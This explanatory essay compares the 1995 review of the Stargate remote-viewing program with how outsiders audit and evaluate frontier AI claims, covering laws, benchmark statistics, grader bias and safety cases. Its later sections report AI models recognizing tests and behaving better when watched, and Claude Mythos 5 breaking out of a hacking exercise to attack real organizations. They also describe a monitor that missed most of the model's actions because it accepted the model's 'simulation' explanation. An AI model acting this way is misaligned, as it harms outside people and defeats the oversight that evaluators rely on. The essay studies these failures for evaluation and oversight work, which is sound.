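| What the model can do at its best | Use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user might have |
| That one model outperforms another | Give both the same tasks, scoring and budget, and a shared or standardized harness |
| That a safeguard holds | Attack it with the strongest method a realistic opponent could use |

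The budget for a test matters as much as the software. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million in a test of hacking ability, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that an evaluator should present such a score as the result for that budget, not as the most the model can do.

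OpenAI also lists ways in which a score can mislead. A model may exploit a flaw in the test, or its training data may have included the answers. It may refuse, or underperform on purpose. The test may be impossible to pass because a file is missing. OpenAI wants evaluators to check for these problems every time and to report how confirmed cases affected the score.

The Stargate experiments show why this is good advice. Jessica Utts had to ask Edwin May about precautions that SAIC had not written down, and some of his answers later changed. A report that met OpenAI's standard would have recorded the precautions at the time.

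But the playbook deals almost entirely with how evaluators should work. It doesn't discuss whether a developer may block a report, or which internal documents it should hand over. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models with Codex, its own coding tool. This is a reasonable way to avoid underestimating a model, since customers use the same tool, but it makes the test depend partly on the developer's own software. OpenAI also leaves out how outsiders should test for misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend. METR and Apollo spend much of their time on this problem.

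### A proposal for proper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) calls for a more demanding kind of outside check. The paper has more than 40 authors from universities, research institutes and evaluation organizations. It defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information, so someone who tests only the public product is not an auditor under this definition, however good the tests are.

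An audit in this sense also covers the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions as well as its models, because even a model used only inside the company can do harm. Auditors would consider deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Not every audit can justify the same confidence, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

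| Level | What the auditor can do | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions on trust and examine the company's systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
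| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice, which means even the best outside checks at the time depended largely on the developer's honesty. The researchers recommended research and early trials to make the top two levels possible.

METR's recent work at Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-1. Its staff work inside the company and studied how the company does research as well as what one model can do. But they have reported on only part of what a full audit would cover, and readers can't easily grade an assessment when the company has removed most of the best evidence.

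Under the proposal, auditors would have to disclose financial ties to the companies they audit, and people moving between auditing and jobs at those companies would have to wait first. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not influence the conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, got the full one. A separate body would supervise the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises accounting firms in the United States. Each audit would state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed. AIR did not need such a rule because Stargate had stopped work before the review began, whereas an AI developer may change its model within days of an audit.

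Several authors work at METR and Apollo, which might gain business or influence from compulsory audits. The paper also notes that not every author endorses every claim. These are reasons to be careful with the paper's view of how urgently the world needs more auditors, but they don't make the levels less useful for comparing audits.

### Are there claims to audit?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has questioned whether auditing is the right model. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies' statements about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions. She recommended that outsiders spend less effort on checking claims and more on producing evidence. Like scientists, they should form hypotheses, find ways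 to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible so that other researchers can judge the conclusions for themselves.

The Stargate reviewers, Utts and Hyman, had an easier task in this respect because they knew exactly which numbers they were arguing about, whereas a statement that an AI model's risk is "low" is not based on any such number.

Cotra's objection is strongest for broad judgments of that kind. Developers also make narrower claims, such as that they ran a certain test before release or that a monitoring system covers all of their AI agents. An auditor with access to the records can check these much as a financial auditor checks an invoice. Auditing and scientific review can work side by side, but scientific review suffers more when a company withholds evidence from the public, because an auditor can say that a claim is true without revealing the proof, while a scientist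 who does that is asking for the trust Cotra wants to avoid relying on.

### What the law requires

Laws in this area require AI developers to publish information, let outsiders check it, or act on what the outsiders find. American state laws deal mostly with publication.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally.

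California's SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, so a developer may lawfully report that it used none. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. But without an audit, the state may have trouble discovering a false statement unless an employee reports it.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law and also does not require outside audits. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them.

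Both laws create a limited duty to act by requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework to delay a model that fails a certain test, it breaks the law by releasing the model anyway. But developers write their own frameworks, and an outside evaluator's advice has no legal force unless the developer has agreed to follow it.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter promise to have independent outsiders evaluate those models unless, for example, they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none, or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Of these rules, the code comes closest to requiring outside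 checks, although it covers evaluations of models, not audits of companies.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. An outsider's finding can therefore have legal consequences in Europe if the Commission chooses to act.

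In the United States, companies including Anthropic have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Under a pledge, each company still chooses its evaluator and negotiates the terms.

### The nearest match to the 1995 review

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports most closely resemble what AIR did for the CIA. In both cases an organization asked outsiders for a written opinion on existing evidence, supplied the internal documents and kept some control over publication. Jurkovic and colleagues had less material than AIR because they had only a single report to read. The METR team that reported in November had more material than AIR and could observe an organization still at work. Unlike AIR, AI evaluators can run their own tests when they doubt a result.

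The main difference is who asked for the review. Anthropic invited METR to judge Anthropic's own arguments, and an AI developer that hires a reviewer usually hopes to see its claims confirmed. The CIA asked AIR to judge work done mostly by other organizations, and the CIA was biased against the claims under review.

Nobody in the United States now oversees AI developers as Congress oversaw Stargate in 1995. The senators did not need the program's consent to order a review, and they controlled its budget. The nearest equivalent is the European Commission's power to appoint experts, which it has had for only four months.

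No current outside review of an AI developer pairs a supporter with a skeptic, as AIR did. METR gave a single institutional view in its work with OpenAI and Anthropic. To copy AIR, a developer would have to give the same internal evidence to a sympathetic expert and one of its sharpest critics, and publish what both wrote.

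## Could such a review check a claimed AI capability?

AIR's panel read about experiments that had already ended and could not order new ones. A panel working that way today could check some claims about what AI systems can do, but for others it would have little except the developer's word. The kind of claim makes the difference. (A benchmark, in the table below, is a standard set of test tasks.)

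| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI proved this theorem" | The proof in a form a computer can check, and experts to read what the theorem states | How the AI found the proof and how much people helped |
| "Our model scores 80 percent on this benchmark" | The tasks, the settings, the grading rules and a way to run the model | That the answers were not in the training data |
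| "Our unreleased model is a big advance" | Access to the model | Nearly everything, if the developer supplies only its own measurements |

### A theorem that a computer can check

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Physicists use this theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. "Exists" means the theory is mathematically well defined. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

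According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company regarded its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to understand them. David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics chairs the five-member Yang–Mills committee. OpenAI therefore approached its own reviewers, who described the claim as one they "had neither expected nor solicited".

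A computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. Suppose someone announces a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean file defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number counts. The computer will accept the proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, and only a person who reads the definition will notice that the theorem is trivial.

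The committee therefore spent its first weeks on definitions. On November 3, Douglas and colleagues reported that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean file with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and with OpenAI's informal version of the argument. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

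The committee also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests. Lean cannot detect this, since a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas. But credit matters for judging the AI, because finishing the proof is a smaller feat if earlier researchers had already done most of the hard work.

The committee caused controversy by withholding OpenAI's material while checking it. Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay so that a result can be released with an explanation of what it does and does not establish. They conceded that the group applying such a policy should not set it. On November 25 they released everything they still held and marked each item as unassessed.

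OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, also needed careful reading. The company announced the proof on a press call before outsiders had seen it. OpenAI later published a paper and a Lean version, which narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

A correct proof is still weak evidence for a general claim such as "our model can do research in mathematical physics". It shows that the system succeeded once, with whatever help it had. The Yang–Mills committee set out to review correctness and credit, not how many attempts had failed, what they had cost or how much people had guided the model. A reviewer would need the developer's logs to find that out.

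### Hacking scores from fifteen benchmarks

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in finding software flaws and in writing "exploits", the inputs or code that use a known flaw to break into a system. Skeptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores. In June, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of all the public evidence it could find.

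Epoch merged scores from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. It then fitted a straight line to the progress since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of the line each model was. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

The review also explained why the skeptics had seen no gap. Some of the published scores came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April was much stronger. Several benchmarks had also become too easy to separate the two models. A reviewer who read the headline scores without checking which version produced them would have reached the wrong conclusion.

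The settings matter as much as the version. On some of these benchmarks a model gets one try at each task, while on OpenAI's simulated networks it passes if any of 16 tries succeeds. If a model succeeds on a single try with probability p, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds one time in ten scores 10 percent with one try and about 81 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁶) with sixteen. A developer could honestly report either score. The higher one matters to an attacker who can try repeatedly without anyone noticing, and the lower one matters to a company that wants a job done on the first attempt.

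Epoch had to correct for faults in the tests too. One benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 real software vulnerabilities, but its creators told Epoch that only 60 to 70 percent of them allow the full exploit a model must produce. So Epoch treated 65 percent as a perfect score and checked that its results did not depend on the exact figure.

But Epoch compiled scores that other people had published, many of them from the developers' own documents. Mythos Preview's perfect score on one of Anthropic's benchmarks came from a remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. The security company XBOW reported results on a private benchmark, and Epoch could not confirm further details with the company. Epoch also had to leave out a result that favored Mythos Preview, because the UK AI Security Institute had not published the average that Epoch needed. In one of the institute's simulated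 networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model ever completed it.

Anthropic's claim about finding software flaws was harder to check because no good public benchmark was left. Epoch instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mythos may not explain the whole increase, because Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

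The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that Mythos was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, but that it was unclear whether Mythos was better at finding flaws. To settle that, someone would have to give Mythos and an older model the same code and the same budget.

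That experiment requires access, which Epoch's review did not use. The UK institute, AISI, had access. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. AISI's tests are better evidence than a developer's own scores because AISI designed them and has used such tests since 2023.

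### Measurements that only the developer can make

Outsiders cannot use the models or data behind some claims. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

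In pretraining, the first and longest-established stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, it is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0. Researchers also use "perplexity", which is e raised to the power of the loss, so they also call the loss "log-perplexity".

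Two days later METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines, meeting in February 2026, to the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 and measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell at a rate of about 2 percent a year before that date and about 14 percent a year after it.

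This review is the most like AIR's of the three. METR could recalculate the slopes and question what they meant, but the models' raw versions and the test text belonged to OpenAI. An outsider who relies on the published figures has to accept that the text stayed out of the training data and that OpenAI measured every model the same way. There were also only 13 models in all, so each of the two lines is based on few points.

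Other readers disputed the interpretation rather than the data. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that METR should have included an ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power. The fast decline would then reflect a company catching up, and might not last. gw called this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" but did not claim it was certainly true.

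This objection is useful because the published curve alone cannot separate catching up from a lasting acceleration. A reviewer would want to know how much computing power each model used and when the research behind it took place. It also helps to have data from a second company. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

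That omission can be large. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The reverse can also happen. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but two broader capability indices did not. To explain this gap, METR has suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, presents this as a hypothesis from a research note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

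Reviewers can ask the developer to fill such gaps. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Written answers are better than guesses and harder to revise than memories, but they still come from the company whose claim is under review.

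### Who grades the answers?

AIR doubted the laboratory results mainly because one man, May, had apparently judged every remote viewing session. Many AI tests also have a single grader, and it is often another language model because having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive.

Some tasks take hardly any judgment to grade. In ExploitGym, a model shows that it has broken into a program by retrieving a secret string, though a language model must still judge whether the break-in used the flaw named in the task. Essays, research reports and legal advice may have no equivalent of the secret string, and the whole score then depends on the grader's opinion.

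Language models can be biased graders. They may give higher scores to answers that are longer, confidently worded, or shown first in a pair. They may also score their own output too highly, so a company that used a model to compare that model's output with the work of human experts could wrongly conclude that the model did better.

In one respect an AI grader is a bigger problem than May, who at least ranked each target blind among decoys. An AI grader usually looks at one answer and decides whether it is good enough, much as Stargate's customers rated the viewers' reports. Any generosity goes straight into the result. If a model's true success rate is p, and the grader passes a fraction w of the failures and rejects a fraction m of the successes, the measured rate is:

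measured rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × w

If the true success rate is 50 percent, a grader that passes 20 percent of the failures and rejects 5 percent of the successes will report 57.5 percent. Grading 10,000 answers instead of 100 will reduce the random error but won't remove this 7.5-point overstatement.

Adding another grader exposes some of these errors, provided that it does not share them. Two copies of one model will often agree because they make the same mistakes, and a model from another company may make them too if it was trained on similar data. Human experts should therefore grade at least a sample of the answers. Reviewers can also restore something like SAIC's decoys by mixing in answers whose quality they know, including polished wrong ones, and counting how many the grader passes.

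### A high score and useful work

An outside review should ask whether a capability is useful as well as real, as AIR did with remote viewing. Both questions came up over Anthropic's Mythos model. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called it "a real technical advance" in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). He thought the alarm about it went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would carry over to real-world use.

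Some organizations that used Mythos Preview on their own software reported practical gains, according to Epoch AI, though their reports are not controlled tests. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, claimed that Mythos Preview and similar models did a year's worth of penetration testing (simulated attacks to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

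The comparison with Stargate is limited because people who use an AI system, unlike an analyst with a remote viewing report, can often check its work before relying on it. Epoch attributed Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A model that is right one time in three can be valuable if its answers are easy to check. An outside review should therefore report how many good answers there are and how much work it takes to find them.

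### Auditing a claimed success rate

Suppose a developer claims that its model fixes 80 percent of reported software bugs on the first try. An outside auditor could check the claim as follows.

The auditor first gets the developer to commit in writing to the model version, the tools, the amount of computing per bug, and what counts as a fix. The auditor then collects bugs that date from after the model's training ended, so the model cannot have memorized the answers, and keeps them from the developer. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and protect them against gaming, instead of just confirming the company's preferred test.

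The number of bugs depends on the precision the auditor wants. For a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 4 percentage points around a rate of 80 percent, the calculation is:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.04² ≈ 384

The auditor rounds this up to 400 and runs the model once on each. Two experienced programmers then grade the fixes separately. The pile also contains fixes written by people, so the graders do not know which ones came from the model. Suppose their verdicts on the model's 400 fixes are these:

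| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A passes** | 276 | 24 |
| **Grader A fails** | 16 | 84 |

The two graders agree on 360 of the 400 fixes, or 90 percent. Grader A passes 75 percent and Grader B 73 percent, so two people who passed fixes at random at those rates would agree 61.5 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieved. Here it is (0.90 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615), or 0.74. That is good, but the success rate could still be anywhere from 69 to 79 percent, depending on how the auditor counts the 40 disputed fixes.

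A third programmer, who does not see the earlier grades, therefore decides the disputed cases and passes 20 of them. The total is 296 fixes out of 400, or 74 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval is:

0.74 ± 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 400) = 0.74 ± 0.043

The interval runs from about 70 to 78 percent, so the claimed 80 percent is too high for these bugs. This does not show that the developer lied. A grader that passed every good fix and also 23 percent of the bad ones would have turned a true 74 percent into 80. The new bugs may also have been harder than the developer's. The auditor can check by running the model on the developer's original bugs and having the same people grade the results. If it again scores close to 74 percent, the original grading was probably too generous. If it scores 80, either the new bugs are harder or the model had seen the old ones before.

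The interval assumes that the 400 results are independent, and the same assumption invalidated several of the early SRI statistics. If the bugs come from 40 programs, with ten from each, a model that does badly on one program may fail most of its ten. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same program, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The interval widens to about 68 to 80 percent, and the audit barely contradicts the claim. An auditor would do better to take one bug from each of 400 programs.

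Such an audit can detect a large exaggeration but not a small one. If the true rate were 78 percent, the auditor would need about 3,200 bugs for an 80 percent chance of showing that it was below 80 percent. For most purposes, a difference of two percentage points would not justify the expense.

### Running the model again

AIR could not rerun the 1992 sessions, because remote viewing depended on particular people and the program had stopped. Anyone who has an AI model's file and enough computing power can run the model again with new tasks, different graders and any suspected flaw in the original test fixed. A dispute like the one between Utts and Hyman need not last for years if both sides can name the test that would change their minds and then run it. For most capability claims, running new tests is therefore better than reviewing the records of old ones.

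Such a review becomes the best available method when the model or its settings are gone. A developer may retire a model, replace it without changing its name, or keep no copy of an early version, such as the one that confused the debate about Mythos. It may also lose the record of which tools and instructions produced a famous score. Some claims are also about a single past event. Running the model again might produce another proof of the Yang–Mills result, or none, but it could not show how much people helped the first time.

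Developers can make later checks possible with little effort by keeping the model file and publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. They can also save the prompts, the software around the model, every attempt including the failures, and the ungraded answers. A reviewer who has the model file can repeat the test, and one who has only the saved answers can still have new people grade them, as Utts and Hyman both wanted for the drawings.

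## Could such a review check a safety result?

A single trial can prove that a model has a capability but not that it is safe, because most safety results are claims that something does not happen, such as a model helping people build weapons or leaving its test environment. A reviewer who finds no failures in the records has learned only that failures were too rare to appear there, or that nobody recognized them.

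### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and an evaluator runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, the evaluator can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would have produced such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

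Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below this limit, or even zero, but the trials cannot show that. Three hundred trials without a failure may be enough for a model that drafts emails, but they are far too few if a single failure could be a disaster.

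A short test can miss even a common failure. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had about a one-in-ten chance of seeing nothing wrong.

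The rule also assumes the trials are independent. One of Anthropic's tests in 2026 used 12 scenarios and ran each five times, for 60 results per model. Finding no failures in 60 independent trials would limit the failure rate to about 5 percent. But if the scenario alone decided the outcome, the repeats would add no information, and finding no failures in 12 scenarios would limit the rate only to about 22 percent.

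Another assumption is that the evaluator notices every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Models that recognize tests

The hardest assumption to check is that the trials resemble real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported that models were less likely to act covertly when they recognized a test.

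If a model can recognize tests, a clean record may be almost worthless. Suppose it recognizes 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only 30 of 300 clean trials are then evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the rate of bad behavior rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. If the model recognizes every test, the trials set no limit. Evaluators rarely know what percentage of tests a model recognizes.

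In several hacking tests, Claude models reached the real internet by accident and broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic investigated, and in September 2026 it reported on a simulated version of such a test, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning.

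In these runs, the belief that nothing was real was associated with worse behavior. Since the models were right about the simulation, Anthropic was cautious about applying the percentages to real use. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 had mistakenly called its surroundings a simulation.

Another of Anthropic's experiments produced the more familiar result. Staff stopped the record of that incident at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic did not consider the difference large.

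The measured failure rate may be too high or too low, so an evaluator can't correct it by adding a safety margin. Comparing the test with records of real use helps, if the developer will share them.

### How to review a safety case

Because trials alone prove little, a developer may combine them with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence and assumptions.

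Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of July 15, has much the same form. The part on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment across many situations. Others concern how far safeguards would limit the harm if the models were misaligned. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

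The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says outsiders can review such an argument by tracing each conclusion back to its evidence and looking for unstated assumptions. Common mistakes include treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, leaving out unfavorable results, and arguing in a circle. The Forum concedes that a system may not work in practice the way its documents describe, and that reviewers who run no tests will miss some weaknesses.

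A reviewer has to check the evidence, the inference drawn from it, and what the developer left out. METR found fault with all three in May 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

Some of the evidence came from a survey about the use of the model. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which mattered more because the sample was small. METR thought it was too small. Even with the count corrected, METR thought the survey results were weak evidence about the overall risk, because the answer choices were too coarse and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research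 before it could do all of the work, which could also be dangerous.

Inferences can also fail when a developer relies on several safeguards at once. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one run out of 100, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous attempt goes undetected once in 10,000 runs. But if whatever causes the model to make the attempt also causes the monitor to miss it, the figure could be as high as one in 100.

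Anthropic found a case of this when it ran a monitor described in its August risk report on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated. When staff removed the explanations and left the actions, it flagged about half. A reviewer who had read only the descriptions of the model and the monitor might well have treated them as independent.

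### What METR's reviews changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with a pilot in 2025. METR received the full text of the report, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team (METR, 2025). The draft was especially useful because a company's internal critics know where to look for weaknesses.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of the people using it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. METR was confident partly because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

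The May review followed the same pattern. METR wrote that if it had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field of research.

So in both cases METR endorsed the developer's conclusion partly for reasons that did not exist when the developer released the model. This is a sound way to judge whether Anthropic turned out to be right, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds at the time. In May, METR explicitly found the report's evidence inadequate.

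The reviews had some visible effects on the documents. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of the sabotage report and another version it received on March 3, and explained how its two reviews differed. In May it recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer choices, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning. Anthropic's August report includes an updated threshold for automated AI research, though this doesn't show that METR's criticism led to the change.

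Jurkovic and colleagues called their review of the August report "relatively lightweight". They changed some wording after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions. The other METR team that reviewed the report had deeper access, and it challenged Anthropic over the early warning threshold.

None of these reviews could prove that a model was safe. They were better at showing that an argument for safety was too weak, which is useful to know before a company relies on the same argument for a more capable model.

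### Anthropic's review of its own incidents

Anthropic's September assessment is the nearest thing to a retrospective review of AI safety, although the developer did the work itself. It began after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records, and on July 30 its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins.

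The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Anthropic believed a model might have reached the internet. It missed a set of transcripts that it should have included. Staff found the set in August, while collecting material for an outside review by METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The rule of three's upper bound of one further incident in 160 million transcripts would mean little here, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and nobody knows how many incidents Claude would overlook.

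The four incidents took place across seven runs, all in tests that the same outside partner had built. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected by mistake. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

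In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It thought its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

New experiments had changed its conclusion. Staff showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the information the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about roughly 1 percent of them.

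Staff also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, after adding evidence that the internet was real. In 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, the model acknowledged that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. After a message stating unambiguously that the system was real, it abandoned its original route every time, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

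Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

An investigator with a model and a complete transcript can change one fact in the transcript and rerun the model many times to see what it does, though the edited version may not match the original conditions exactly. AIR's reviewers could not test Edwin May's 1992 decisions this way.

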